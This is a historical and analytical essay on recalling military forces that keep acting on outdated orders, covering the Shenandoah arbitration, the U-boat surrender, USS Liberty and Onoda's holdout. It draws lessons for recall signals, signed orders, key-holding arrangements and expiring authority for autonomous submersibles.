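Britain and the United States settled their wider quarrel over Confederate raiders by arbitration at Geneva in 1872, under the Treaty of Washington. New Zealand Gazette's *Arbitration Award and Despatch* prints the ruling on the Shenandoah. All five arbitrators agreed that Britain had not failed in its duties as a neutral before the ship reached Melbourne. By three votes to two, they held Britain responsible for her actions after that, which covered 29 of her 38 prizes, because the authorities in Melbourne had been negligent.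 The treaty's rules barred a neutral from letting a warring state recruit men in its ports and required it to take proper care to prevent this.

Britain had objected that the forty recruits did not cause the later captures. The Gazette printed Britain's argument that the ship was never meant for fighting and had begun her first cruise with no more men than she still had at Melbourne after the desertions. This argument has some force, since she had taken nine prizes with a small crew. The Gazette also reported that Britain thought it dangerous to let a state leave a raider at large without making effective efforts to stop her, and later claim compensation from the neutral state.

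The majority based its decision on the recruitment, and would have reached the same decision whether or not the war was over in June. A neutral state that let a warring state refit autonomous vessels in its harbours might face a similar claim for whatever the vessels did once nobody could recall them.

### Recalling the U-boats

By 1945 a navy could send the same order to all its submarines within minutes. On 4 May Admiral Karl Dönitz, the longtime commander of the U-boats who had succeeded Hitler as head of state, ordered the boats at sea to stop attacking and return to base.

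The legal end of the fighting came in stages. The agreement printed in ibiblio's *The German Surrender Documents* required German forces in the Netherlands, north-west Germany and Denmark, including naval ships in those areas, to stop fighting at 08:00 on 5 May. The general surrender followed early on 7 May and took effect at 23:01 on 8 May, according to HyperWar's *German Surrender Documents*. So for more than three days, a U-boat captain off the American coast had an order from his admiral to stop, while the surrender in force covered only north-western Europe.

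U-boats sank at least three ships in that interval. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe* lists the steamer Black Point, sunk off Rhode Island on 5 or 6 May, and two merchant ships lost off Scotland on the night of 7 May. The sinkings alone do not show whether the captains had missed the order, disbelieved it or ignored it. By then most boats had a snorkel, a breathing tube that let them run their engines under water. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic* explains that this made them much harder to find. Boats that stayed under water to hide also spent less time listening to the radio, so they could easily miss the order.

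Even a captain who was listening could have been confused. The navy had a codeword, *Regenbogen* ("rainbow"), for sinking its own boats to keep them from the enemy, and crews had already scuttled 55 in the Baltic and North Sea between 1 and 4 May. On 5 May, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Dönitz's staff apparently sent the codeword and then cancelled it within eight minutes. Another signal on 8 May ordered crews not to sink or destroy their boats. A captain who received only some of these signals could have been left with a genuine order that no longer applied.

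On 8 May the British Admiralty ordered U-boats at sea to surface, fly a black flag or pennant, report to the nearest Allied radio station, and travel on the surface to their assigned port, as N.Z. Press Association's *Surrender of Navy* reported. Merchant ships were to report their positions without using code.

Surfacing and flying a flag protected both sides. A submarine on the surface is easy to see and has given up its main advantage, and the flag showed aircraft crews that it was surrendering. The submarine's crew had a way to give up without being bombed, which was a serious worry because a British patrol plane sank a U-boat on the last night of the fighting. The Allies sent these orders through the Germans' own communications system. Under the surrender terms collected in the University of Pennsylvania's *German surrender*, a German officer had to bring them the navy's radio frequencies,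 call signs and codes.

Most of the U-boat force seems to have complied. Legion Magazine, a Canadian veterans' publication, counts at least 150 boats that surrendered at sea or at their bases, but it does not separate those that had to be reached by radio from those already in harbour. A press report of the time, preserved by Papers Past, gave a guess of 200 to 300 German boats, about a third of them at sea. That would be 65 to 100 boats at sea, too rough an estimate to calculate what share of them obeyed.

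Dönitz sent a final message on 10 May to persuade crews who had already received the surrender order to accept it. He praised their struggle as incomparably heroic and asked them for one more sacrifice, which was to follow the surrender instructions unconditionally. He told them that obeying would not stain their honour and would spare Germany severe penalties.

### USS Liberty and a changed order

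A force can also have a stale order while the war is still going on. On the night of 7 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the American high command decided that USS Liberty, an intelligence ship, was too close to the Egyptian coast and should move away. The next day, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked her about 13 miles off the coast, killing 34 of her crew. An investigating subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives counted 75 wounded, while *Attack on the USS Liberty*, a military research paper, gives 171.

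USS Liberty's orders dated from 1 June, before the war, and let the ship come as close as 12.5 nautical miles to Egypt and 6.5 to Israel. On 5 June the commander of the U.S. Sixth Fleet told his own ships to stay 100 miles out. Liberty did not come under his control until 7 June, and he did not extend the rule to the ship then. He later told investigators that he would have moved Liberty on 5 June if he had had full control of the ship and had understood its mission.

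*Remember the Liberty*, published by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, reprints the subcommittee's 1971 account of five messages meant to move the ship. The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time, and the attack began at 12:10 on 8 June.

| Released | Sender and order | What happened to Liberty's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June, 22:41 | Joint Chiefs of Staff: stay 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel | The Pentagon sent it at 13:15 the next day, to the Philippines by mistake. It went out on the ship's broadcast at 21:35. |
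| 8 June, 01:10 | Joint Chiefs: stay 100 miles away; this cancels the earlier order | The Pentagon sent it to the Philippines at 03:50. The station there corrected the address, but the Pentagon forwarded it to NSA headquarters, where clerks filed it. |
| 8 June, 04:55 | Navy headquarters in London to the Sixth Fleet: carry out the 100-mile order | London did not send her a copy. |
| 8 June, 06:25 | European Command to Navy headquarters in London: carry out the 100-mile order | It passed through several relay stations and went out at 16:46. |
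| 8 June, 09:17 | Sixth Fleet to Liberty: move | The fleet sent it at 10:35. A relay at Asmara, in Eritrea, passed it to Greece by mistake, and it went out at 15:25. |

The subcommittee called this "one of the most incredible failures of communications" in the Defense Department's history, but the errors were ordinary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Report of the JCS Fact Finding Team* (1967) explains that most Navy messages to ships at sea went to the Pacific, so a routing clerk in the Pentagon assumed that this one did too. The same habit misrouted both of the Joint Chiefs' orders. Message traffic in the Mediterranean had almost doubled in the week before the attack, and senders marked more of their messages urgent to get them delivered quickly, which slowed all of them. When the Sixth Fleet finally released its order, eight messages of equal or higher priority were waiting in the same office.

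At 23:50 on 7 June, more than an hour before the 100-mile order went out in writing, a duty officer in Washington tried to speed things up by telephoning Navy headquarters in London on a secure line to ask for the ship to be moved. The officer who took the call promised to pass the request on at once, but his deputy chief of staff told him to wait. Even on a secure line, the headquarters accepted spoken orders only from an admiral or general, or from a caller who could give the reference number of a written order. London asked European Command for the number. Washington, meanwhile, had told a different desk at European Command that London had promised to act, so the staff there concluded that they had nothing to do. About three hours passed before anyone compared what each office had been told.

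The Sixth Fleet had the order by about 05:00. Its staff had a message to Liberty ready for approval by 06:30, but the officer who had to release it was preparing for a press briefing. The fleet could have called the ship on a voice circuit but did not. After the attack knocked out her antennas, Liberty's crew got a voice radio working within minutes and used it to call for help.

The U.S. Defense Department's *Chronology Events* found it "extremely unlikely" that the *Liberty* could have received the 100-mile order and acted on it in time. That may be true of the message system as it worked that night, but the ship had time to move. She needed to cover at least another 87 miles, which would have taken a little over five hours at the 16.5 knots she had averaged on the way in. A voice call at 05:00 would have given her seven hours. None of this explains why Israel attacked her. Israel apologised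 and offered compensation, according to JTA's *Navy Court of Inquiry Gives Report on Liberty Incident*.

Headquarters also had a poor idea of where Liberty was. She had warned on 2 June that her position reports might be late, because she had to stop collecting signals to transmit. The Joint Chiefs' team thought this warning had lulled everyone into accepting her silence. Her reports for 3 to 6 June sat in a backlog, and two of them were filed without being delivered. The commands assumed she was on schedule when she was almost a day ahead.

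On 6 June 1967, the Sixth Fleet sent USS Liberty a message and asked her to acknowledge it. The message went out on the Morocco broadcast shortly before the ship switched, as planned, to the one from Asmara, and she never answered. The fleet noticed and began to trace the message, but had not finished when the attack on the ship began.

The sources disagree about whether one of the orders reached the ship in time. The House subcommittee found that none of the five had reached her by noon. The Joint Chiefs' team recorded that European Command's message went out on the Asmara broadcast at 10:59, over an hour before the attack, but could not establish whether she received it because her records had been destroyed. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* states that she did receive a message just before the attack telling her to act on an order from the Joint Chiefs.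 If this account is right, only one recall arrived in time, and it did not repeat the distance given in the Joint Chiefs' order, which she had never received.

The ship might not have moved at once even if the Joint Chiefs' order had arrived. They had sent her a copy for information and left her superiors to give the actual command. In a later review, described in NSA's history of the attack, staff asked whether a typical captain would act on such a copy.

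### Sending a recall

Sending a message several times helps only if the copies can fail separately. Liberty was supposed to receive five orders warning her, but the Pentagon misrouted two of them for the same reason, and every copy meant for her had to go out on one broadcast that passed through Asmara. Bulloch's letter went to many places, but in each it would have waited for a ship that was avoiding ports. The papers that did reach Waddell were aboard ships he stopped. Bulloch might have done better to ask the American government to put his order aboard its own merchant ships in the Pacific. The order would still have come too late for the whalers, but it might have reached Waddell on his way to San Francisco.

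An autonomous submersible needs a separate receiver for each channel. A satellite antenna, a low-frequency radio and a sonar receiver that recognises a coded sound in the water would each fail for different reasons. A second antenna tuned to the same satellite would add very little, because neither antenna would work if that satellite were lost. A ship could send the coded sound even if both satellites and shore stations were gone.

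Every copy should contain the whole order: who must stop, when, where to go, and which earlier orders it cancels. European Command's message to Liberty relied on a reference to another message, and a U-boat crew that heard the scuttling codeword but not its cancellation would have sunk their boat needlessly. A human officer can ask what a reference means. Software told to carry out an order it does not have will do whatever its programmer chose for that case, which is probably nothing.

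The sender should ask for an acknowledgement and decide in advance how long to wait before trying another way. The Sixth Fleet asked for one but set no deadline, so its inquiry was still going on two days later. An acknowledgement can never give complete certainty, and sending one may give away the position of a hidden force such as a submarine. The Allied instructions of May 1945 ordered U-boats out of hiding first, so reporting then added little risk. A ceasefire could likewise require autonomous submersibles to surface, switch on a light or radio beacon, and stay where they were until someone collected them.

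This only works if the other side knows the signal and has ordered its own forces not to fire on a unit that uses it. The two governments would have to agree on the signal along with the ceasefire, and keep to the agreement. Britain's change of policy on the Shenandoah shows the risk if they don't. Waddell never learned of the change, but a captain who heard that the authorities were seizing ships that came in to disarm would have had good reason to stay at sea.

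Neutrals and enemies can often reach a force when its own side cannot. Britain had ships and consuls in the Pacific when the Confederacy had neither. In 1945 the Allies controlled the sea, but German crews still trusted their own commanders, so the surrender needed both sides. An enemy warship may be the only vessel close enough to signal a lost uncrewed submersible, though the owner would first have to give the enemy a code that could stop it. The difficulty with a crewed force is that a careful officer has most reason to doubt a recall delivered by the enemy.

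## Making a recall believed

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, went on fighting on a Philippine island until March 1974. Leaflets, letters, newspapers and his brother's voice all reached the island, and by his own account he took every one for an enemy trick. His memoir, *No Surrender*, published later that year, is the best-known version of the story, but parts of it are doubtful.

### Onoda's orders

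Onoda trained at a branch of the Nakano School, where the Japanese army taught guerrilla warfare and espionage. He flew to the Philippines in December 1944 with 21 other new commandos. According to Barnett, writing for the Warfare History Network, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi gave them their assignments on 26 December. Onoda, who was 22, went alone to Lubang, an island about 19 miles long to the south-west of Manila. His orders were to wreck its airstrip and harbour pier before the Allies landed and to lead guerrilla fighting there. They forbade him to surrender or kill himself.

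A general also told Onoda that it might take three years or five, but "whatever happens we'll come back for you". Barnett attributes this promise to Akira Muto, the chief of staff of the army in the Philippines, while the history website Damn Interesting attributes it to the division commander.

Bathurst had told Pakenham in 1814 which event would end his orders and what sort of messenger would bring the news. Onoda's superiors gave him no such instruction. They had only promised to come back for him, which implied that he would know the war was over when the Japanese army came to fetch him, so no leaflet or letter could be enough.

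Officers on Lubang who outranked Onoda stopped him from carrying out the demolitions, and the Americans landed on 28 February 1945. Most of the garrison soon died or surrendered. Onoda led three men into the mountains: Private Yuichi Akatsu, Corporal Shoichi Shimada and Private First Class Kinshichi Kozuka.

Akatsu left the others in September 1949 and surrendered six months later. The remaining three regarded him as a deserter and became more cautious. Philippine soldiers training in the mountains came across them in May 1954 and killed Shimada. In October 1972 Onoda and Kozuka set fire to a field near the village of Tilik to rob the farmers' bags. They usually expected the police to take fifteen minutes, but this time a farmer ran for help at the first shot and three policemen arrived in five. The policemen shot Kozuka, and Onoda escaped.

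### The people of Lubang

Trefalt (2003) reports in *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975* that the group killed more than thirty islanders after 1945. Dash (2015), in *Final straggler*, gives thirty killed and a hundred wounded. These totals rest largely on what villagers told reporters, but Mia Stewart, an Australian film-maker whose mother grew up on Lubang, has at least six death certificates based on police reports.

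One of the dead was Stewart's great-uncle, Emelio Viaña. HistoryNet, which interviewed Stewart, reports that a Japanese soldier shot him on 8 March 1961 as he drank coffee on his farm. His two teenage sons, one of them wounded, got him into a boat, and he bled to death as they rowed. In 1964 Ayong Tagle was resting in a hut beside a rice field when Onoda and Kozuka arrived. The other men ran, and one came back to find him beheaded. His daughter, who was six at the time, told Stewart decades later that nobody had ever asked her about it.

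Onoda left these killings out of his memoir, in which he wrote of "guerrilla tactics" and of requisitioning cattle and rice. Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014) quotes Gerry Villaflores, a guide and former village councillor on Lubang, as saying the group was not atrocious when it plundered, but also reports bitterness and anger among families who had lost relatives. When Onoda visited in 1996, the council of Looc, the town where Stewart's family lived, asked him to compensate the families of seven people.

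### The messages he rejected

Onoda's group first heard of the surrender in October 1945, when other Japanese soldiers showed them a note that islanders had left. It gave 15 August as the end of the war and told them to come down from the mountains. The four men decided it was Allied propaganda, because people had shot at them since that date. Towards the end of the year, aircraft dropped leaflets with a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines. The group examined the text and judged it a forgery.

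About forty other Japanese soldiers on Lubang surrendered in March 1946. They later remembered surrendering because they had realised the war was over, but Onoda attributed their surrender to hunger.

In February 1952 an aircraft dropped letters and photographs from the families of the three men still in hiding, who also took these for a trick. Their suspicion was not absurd, because even if the letters were genuine, an enemy occupying Japan could have forced the families to write them. Onoda's elder brother Toshio called to him through a loudspeaker on the island in 1954 and again in 1959, but he could have been coerced too.

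After the 1959 search, the Japanese government declared that the men had died five years earlier and agreed with the Philippine government to disregard further reports of them. It ignored two news agency reports, in 1960 and 1962, that blamed Japanese soldiers for murder and assault on Lubang. Viaña and Tagle died during the years when nobody was trying to reach Onoda.

The search parties had left newspapers and magazines behind, hoping that ordinary news from Japan would persuade Hiroo Onoda. *Au nom du Japon*, the French edition of his memoir (La Manufacture de livres), explains how he interpreted them. He believed that Japan would never surrender while a single Japanese was alive. If Japan had lost, all the Japanese would be dead and there would be no Japanese newspapers, so he took the newspapers as proof that it had not lost. He also read them for coded messages from the Japanese command,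 and concluded that Japan had put Mao at the head of China as part of an East Asian league.

Given that belief, further evidence could only make Onoda more certain. The searchers' best proof of peace was a cheerful newspaper full of advertisements, which he took as the strongest evidence yet that the war was still going on.

Kozuka's death set off the largest search for Onoda, from October 1972 to April 1973. Officials from Tokyo, Philippine troops and police worked in shifts from three starting points. Onoda's brother called to him again, his sister called too, and his father came at the age of 83. A photograph published by HistoryNet shows Kozuka's brother calling on Onoda to surrender. The searchers also dropped leaflets from helicopters and put up an advertising balloon.

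People in Japan telephoned newspapers with suggestions, such as playing a recording of the Emperor saying the war was over. Onoda knew the search parties were there and kept away from them. They had arrived with soldiers and, at first, dogs, just after the police killed his last companion. His father told the press that his son was unlikely to come out now that he had proof he would be shot.

### Suzuki and Taniguchi

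Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old who had spent years wandering the world, told friends he was going to look for Lieutenant Onoda, a panda and the Abominable Snowman. On Lubang he listened to the residents for a few days, then pitched a tent near a place the searchers had named after Onoda's home prefecture. On the evening of 20 February 1974 he was cooking dinner when an armed man in tattered clothes called out to him.

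Dash thinks Suzuki succeeded because a lone eccentric was plainly not an enemy unit. Onoda first made sure that nobody else was around. He later wrote that he might have shot Suzuki if Suzuki had not been wearing socks. He reasoned that an islander who could afford socks would also have had shoes.

Suzuki told him that the war was over. "It isn't over for me," Onoda replied. They talked through most of the night, though Onoda would not touch the tinned food until Suzuki had eaten some. At dawn he said he would surrender if his immediate superior, Taniguchi, ordered him to in person. Suzuki promised to come back to the same spot and left with photographs to prove that they had met.

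Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, camped with Suzuki at the meeting place on 4 March and waited five days. On 9 March Onoda came and stood to attention while Taniguchi gave him his orders, which Onoda later printed in his memoir. Under the Imperial Command, the Fourteenth Area Army, the force that had defended the Philippines, had ceased all combat. A numbered order from military headquarters relieved Onoda's unit, the Special Squadron, of its duties. Its members were to stop operations at once and report to the nearest superior officer or, if they could not find one, contact the American or Philippine forces and follow their directions.

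National Archives' *Onoda of the Jungle* (2023) traces the news through American diplomatic telegrams, starting with one the embassy in Tokyo sent on 11 March. By then the surrender had become a show. Onoda had wanted to wash and shave before leaving the mountains, but Taniguchi stopped him because President Ferdinand Marcos wanted to see him as he was. Marcos pardoned him for everything he had done on the island. According to Stewart, the local authorities had to hold back people who wanted to kill him, and nobody investigated the deaths.

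Persuading Onoda took more than finding the right officer. Trefalt lists Taniguchi among those who searched Lubang in 1972–73, when Onoda stayed hidden. By 1974 Onoda had chosen him as the messenger, and the two sides had a place to meet. Taniguchi came into the jungle without troops, accompanied by Suzuki, whom Onoda had already tested. By then someone had asked Onoda what he would accept as proof. The searchers might have tried that in 1952, for example by leaving paper and a pencil with the family letters.

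Taniguchi's order also had no legal force. The Fourteenth Area Army, the Special Squadron and the headquarters had all ceased to exist in 1945, and Taniguchi was a private citizen. Strictly speaking, the order should have come from Shizuo Yokoyama, the general who had commanded Onoda's division and issued his orders, but he was dead. The order worked because it came from someone Onoda recognised and named the units he had served in.

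### Whether he already knew

Onoda, a trained intelligence officer, had a stack of newspapers and a transistor radio he had looted in 1965. On the night he met Suzuki, he talked knowledgeably about many subjects, including the discovery of another Japanese soldier on Guam two years earlier. He ought to have worked out that the war was over.

Other veterans of Lubang confronted Onoda at the launch of his memoir in a Tokyo hotel and accused him of lying about the battle there, and the staff threw them out. One said that many Nakano graduates had surrendered when they should have, and that a man who took thirty years to notice the end of a war must have been a terrible intelligence officer.

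The most damaging witness was Tsuda Shin, who had ghostwritten Onoda's memoir. Two years later Tsuda published his own book. According to Documentary, he was convinced in it that Onoda knew the war was over and had enjoyed killing. *An Imaginary Hero*, a page on Searching for Onoda where Stewart promotes her film and a translation of Tsuda's book, adds that Tsuda's son says Onoda told him so.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The son's claim is a recollection he published on a blog decades later, and the radio and newspapers prove only that Onoda had the news. Tsuda, however, was attacking a successful book he had written himself, while Onoda was alive to answer him. Onoda's account of the coded newspapers could be sincere, or he could have invented it to make his choice look like a mistake. Trefalt does not settle the question, and Stewart says she cannot prove it either way.

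If Onoda did know the war was over, his demand for an order from Taniguchi, his superior, still makes sense. He had forbidden his men to give up and two of them had died, so surrendering because of a leaflet would have meant admitting that they had died needlessly. The order made stopping someone else's decision. It also brought witnesses and a safe way off an island where many people wanted him dead. A force being recalled may therefore need a respectable way to stop as well as the news that the war is over, and one messenger can bring both.

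### Holdouts who stopped sooner

Captain Sakae Oba led a group of soldiers and civilians in the hills of Saipan after the Americans took the island in July 1944. He came down with his remaining men on 1 December 1945, after a Japanese general sent him written orders to surrender. Those orders were similar to the proof that satisfied Onoda. Oba gave up less than four months after Japan surrendered because the Americans could find a general whose authority he accepted.

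On Peleliu, about thirty men under Lieutenant Ei Yamaguchi stayed in the caves until April 1947, when the Americans brought in a Japanese admiral to convince them that the war was over. These men and Oba's had the same training as the Lubang group and faced the same risk that messages were forged. In both cases an officer from their own side dealt with them within two years of the surrender. On Lubang the leaflets carried a general's name, but no senior officer came in the first months, when doubts about the surrender were most reasonable and most of the killing had not yet happened.

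Sergeant Shoichi Yokoi hid on Guam until two local hunters found him in January 1972. Hatashin notes in *Private Yokoi's War and Life on Guam, 1944–1972* that newspapers made him a "no surrender man". Yokoi himself said he had been ashamed to come home alive. He lived in a hole he had dug and did not regularly attack the islanders, who treated him warmly when they found him. Two of his former companions, Bunzo Minagawa and Masashi Ito, had come out in 1960. Ito had stayed in hiding for years after finding leaflets about the end of the war. Both men flew to Guam to assure Yokoi that nobody would kill him.

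Better proof of the surrender would not have helped with a man like Yokoi, because he was afraid of what would happen to him. Trefalt gives fear, shame and disbelief, singly or together, as the reasons these soldiers hid. A leaflet that only announces the surrender addresses only disbelief. Dönitz's last message to the U-boat crews, some of whom may have doubted the order to surrender, addressed shame, and Minagawa and Ito addressed fear by turning up alive.

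Yokoi also chose to hide rather than attack people, as Onoda could have done. A soldier who cannot tell whether the war is over can make that choice, just as Waddell could have released his prizes on bond.

### How Japan recalled its own armies

Most of the several million Japanese soldiers laid down their arms within weeks, and Onoda was an exception. Trefalt writes that the army and navy strongly discouraged surrender and made no provision for retreat or defeat, so in August 1945 the government had to rely on whatever authority it still had to make soldiers believe the order to stop fighting.

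The Emperor announced the decision in a recording that Japanese radio broadcast on 15 August. Almost no one in the audience had ever heard his voice, so it was little proof that the message was genuine. He spoke in formal court language that many listeners could not follow, and never used the word surrender. The broadcast convinced people partly because it came over the national radio network, with announcers to explain it, and because their own officers then confirmed it. A soldier alone with a receiver would have had far less reason to believe it, so a recording of the Emperor would probably have failed on Lubang.

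Written orders then came through the ordinary chain of command. Imperial General Headquarters ordered its forces to cease fire, and on 17 August the Emperor issued a separate message to soldiers and sailors. The armies in China and much of South-East Asia still had their headquarters and radio links, so their commanders could check an order through channels they already used.

The court also sent three princes, all army officers, to carry the Emperor's decision overseas in person. Prince Asaka went to China, Prince Kan'in to the headquarters in South-East Asia, and Prince Takeda to Manchuria and Korea. An enemy able to fake a radio message would have found it very hard to fake a prince whom the commanders knew by sight. A prince could also answer questions, and his presence disproved the most dangerous rumour, that politicians had surrendered against the Emperor's will.

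Princes could visit only headquarters, and each general then had to convince the officers below him. On some of the fiercer fronts, troops did not hear of the surrender for days or weeks. Others heard of it but refused to accept it. Major Satoshi Okajima led a group of dissident soldiers inside Japan after the broadcast and killed himself on 20 August when the attempt failed. The men who ended up in the mountains of Lubang were at the bottom of this chain of command and had lost contact with it before the surrender.

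### Two ways to get it wrong

A force's false acceptance rate is the share of forged recalls it would obey, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine ones it would refuse. For a given kind of evidence, a stricter check lowers the first rate but raises the second. If a unit will stop for any leaflet in good Japanese, the enemy can forge a recall with a printer and a translator. If it will stop only for a particular major, the enemy has almost no chance of deceiving it, but the unit's own government has almost no chance of recalling it when the major is dead or nobody knows that he is the one to send.

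Suppose that a navy has 100 submersibles at sea, and that each receives one recall. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Loose check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| If the recall is genuine, submersibles that ignore it | 2 | 70 |
| If the recall is forged, submersibles that obey it | 60 | 1 |

The strict check looks much better during the war, because a forged recall would take one submersible out of action instead of sixty, but on the day of the ceasefire it leaves seventy submersibles still hunting.

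The right choice also depends on how likely a recall is to be genuine before anyone examines it. Suppose that only one in ten wartime recalls is genuine, so that 1,000 recalls include 100 genuine ones and 900 forgeries. The loose check passes 98 genuine recalls and 540 forgeries, so only about 15 per cent of the recalls it passes are genuine. The strict check passes 30 genuine recalls and 9 forgeries, so about 77 per cent of those it passes are genuine. An officer who refuses to trust leaflets in wartime is therefore being sensible. Years later nobody has any reason to forge a recall, and the strict check's only effect is to reject genuine ones.

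Onoda judged messages by the wartime standard for 28 years. He might have asked how long the enemy would keep dropping leaflets and family photographs just for three riflemen. Each further year should have made it harder to believe that the messages were forged.

If 70 per cent of the submersibles ignore a genuine recall, and the navy sends five recalls that fail independently, only about 17 of the 100 will ignore all five. If an enemy sends five forgeries, the strict check would let at least one through in about 5 submersibles, and the loose check in 99. The leaflets and letters on Lubang, like the orders meant for USS Liberty, did not fail independently. The holdouts on Lubang rejected every message because they believed the enemy controlled everything that came from Japan, and they would have rejected a sixth or a tenth for the same reason.

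A force can also respond according to how sure it is that a recall is genuine. A submersible could stop attacking and wait when a recall passes the loose check, but surface and surrender only when one passes the strict check. The enemy could still gain a pause by forging a recall, so the navy would have to limit how long a submersible waits for confirmation.

### What persuaded people

In nearly all these cases the holdout or commander dealt with a person he knew, or at least a familiar kind of person. Taniguchi had given Onoda his assignments, and the overseas commanders knew the princes. Oba and the Peleliu group dealt with officers of their own forces. A person is hard to impersonate and can answer questions that a forger would not expect. But a person can also act under duress, as a captive general might, which is a reason to send someone who is visibly free.

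Agreeing on a sign in advance is easier than sending a person. Suzuki and Onoda took one night to agree that theirs would be Taniguchi's presence at the same spot. The army could have arranged a sign in December 1944 by giving each commando a phrase reserved for the end of the war. But the generals would have had to discuss defeat with men they were sending to fight to the last, and the training that Trefalt describes did not allow for that.

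A recall that names the order it cancels is also easier to believe. Taniguchi named Onoda's unit, cited the command that relieved it, and told him what to do next. A unit on special duty may think that a general announcement that the war is over does not apply to it, especially if its commander told it never to surrender.

### Keys, and who may use them

Machines can check where an order comes from far better than Onoda could. In a digital signature scheme, headquarters keeps a secret number, the private key, and every weapon carries a matching public key. Headquarters combines the private key with the text of the recall to produce a signature, and the weapon uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that text. If anyone changes a word, the test fails. An enemy who captures a weapon gets only the public key, which can test signatures but cannot make them. With a sound scheme,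 a weapon therefore almost never accepts a forged recall, and it rejects a genuine one only if the message arrives damaged.

An enemy could record a genuine signed recall from an exercise or an earlier truce and replay it with its signature still valid, so each recall needs a serial number or date and the name of the operation it ends. A signature also cannot prove that the signer was acting freely. In May 1945, Allied officers sent orders to the U-boats through the German navy's own system, using its codes, and a modern weapon would also accept orders sent that way. This is useful at the end of a lost war, but in the middle of a war it would let an enemy who seized a headquarters disarm a fleet.

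The greater danger is that the private key will be stolen or lost. An enemy who steals it can forge recalls that every weapon will accept. If a missile destroys the headquarters and the only copy of the key, the weapons in the field will reject all later recalls, and no messenger can reason with them as Suzuki reasoned with Onoda. Spare copies involve the same trade-off, since they make loss less likely but theft more likely.

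To reduce the risk of losing a signing key or letting the enemy copy it, cryptographers can split the power to sign among several people, so that a set number of them must act together. In an invented example, each holder might have a 20 per cent chance of losing their key material in the war and a 5 per cent chance of letting the enemy copy it.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can send a recall | Chance that the enemy can forge one |
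|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 20% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | 0.03% | 23% |
| Five holders, any three of whom must sign | 6% | 0.1% |

Splitting the key among five people is better on both counts than giving it to one, but only if the risks they face are independent. If all five work in one bunker, a single bomb can kill them all.

Schemes of this kind leave open who the holders should be, and by the end of a war the obvious ones may be gone. Bulloch was only a naval agent in Liverpool when he wrote to recall the Shenandoah, and the government that had appointed him had collapsed. Taniguchi had become a bookseller by the time he recalled Onoda. Waddell and Onoda could decide to accept an irregular messenger, but a weapon has only the list its makers loaded. Before launch, a government therefore has to name the officers who may issue a recall if the headquarters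 is gone, the order in which they succeed one another, and who may issue a recall if the state no longer exists.

That last person would probably have to be an outsider, such as a neutral government. States will dislike giving a foreigner a key to their weapons, but they could reduce the risk by using a key that can only stop an attack. Anyone who stole it could disarm the weapons but couldn't attack with them. Arkhipov had a similar power on B-59, where he could block a launch but not order one alone.

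Two rival governments may both claim the right to command a weapon. Its makers could program it to stop if either one signs a recall, but in a civil war each side could then disarm the other's weapons. The makers would therefore have to choose in advance between a weapon that stops too easily and one that may never stop. If everyone on the list of people who can sign a recall is dead, the weapon will stop only if its authority to act is set to expire.

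## Giving orders that expire unless renewed

A force may hesitate to obey a recall, even one it believes, because it does not know whether the enemy has been recalled too. Computer scientists have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they have agreed to stop. An order that expires avoids this problem because the force stops at a set time by its own clock, without having to reach any agreement that day.

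### The two generals

The proof uses a story about two divisions of one army, camped on hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost in the dark or be captured. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit the problem to Jim Gray, who described it in 1978, though Akkoyunlu and colleagues had published a version in 1975.

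General A sends a messenger to General B proposing an attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A does not know this, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, he does not know whether that message arrived. Every further message leaves its sender with the same doubt, so the generals never attack, even if the messenger gets through every time.

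A cleverer exchange of messages would not help. Suppose some plan works, and take the working plan that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone under a working plan, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the choice of the plan with the fewest. The only plan left has no messages, and under it B never hears about the attack.

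Two enemy commanders who will each stop fighting only if the other stops are in the same position as the two generals, or a worse one. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* treats the two generals as a team whose only opponent is the environment, which controls whether messages arrive. Commanders on opposite sides of a war may also gain by pretending a message never arrived.

Although the proof rules out certainty, Halpern and Moses point out that if messages are likely enough to arrive, the generals can adopt a plan under which, when one attacks, the other very probably will too. That is usually good enough for two armies, but it is less reassuring to a government that has promised that none of its submersibles will fire.

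### What each side knows about the other

Halpern and Moses explain the generals' failure in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They prove that the generals can attack together only if the attack is common knowledge between them, and each message that arrives adds at most one of these levels.

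They illustrate the idea with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each can see only the other's forehead, so both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice doesn't know whether she is muddy, so she cannot tell whether Bob sees any mud. Their father now announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove to be muddy. Both say no. Alice then realises that Bob must see mud on her, because otherwise he would have known that he was the muddy one, and Bob reasons the same way. The father told them only what each already knew, but it helped because he told them together, and telling each child privately would not have worked.

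Two enemy captains who meet in a strait after a ceasefire may each have received the order to stop without knowing that the other has too. Each then keeps his weapons ready and may fire at the first suspicious turn. Their governments could reduce the danger by announcing the ceasefire on a frequency that both navies monitor, and by telling each captain when the opposing ships have acknowledged it.

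### What a shared clock restores

Halpern and Moses prove that when any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot give a group common knowledge of anything it would not have commonly known without them. But if the group shares a clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any message.

The generals fail because there is no moment at which both of their states of knowledge change together. *Common knowledge revisited* raises the possibility that common knowledge is out of reach because each person would have to learn infinitely many facts. That cannot be the whole obstacle, since the clock supplies all of those facts at once.

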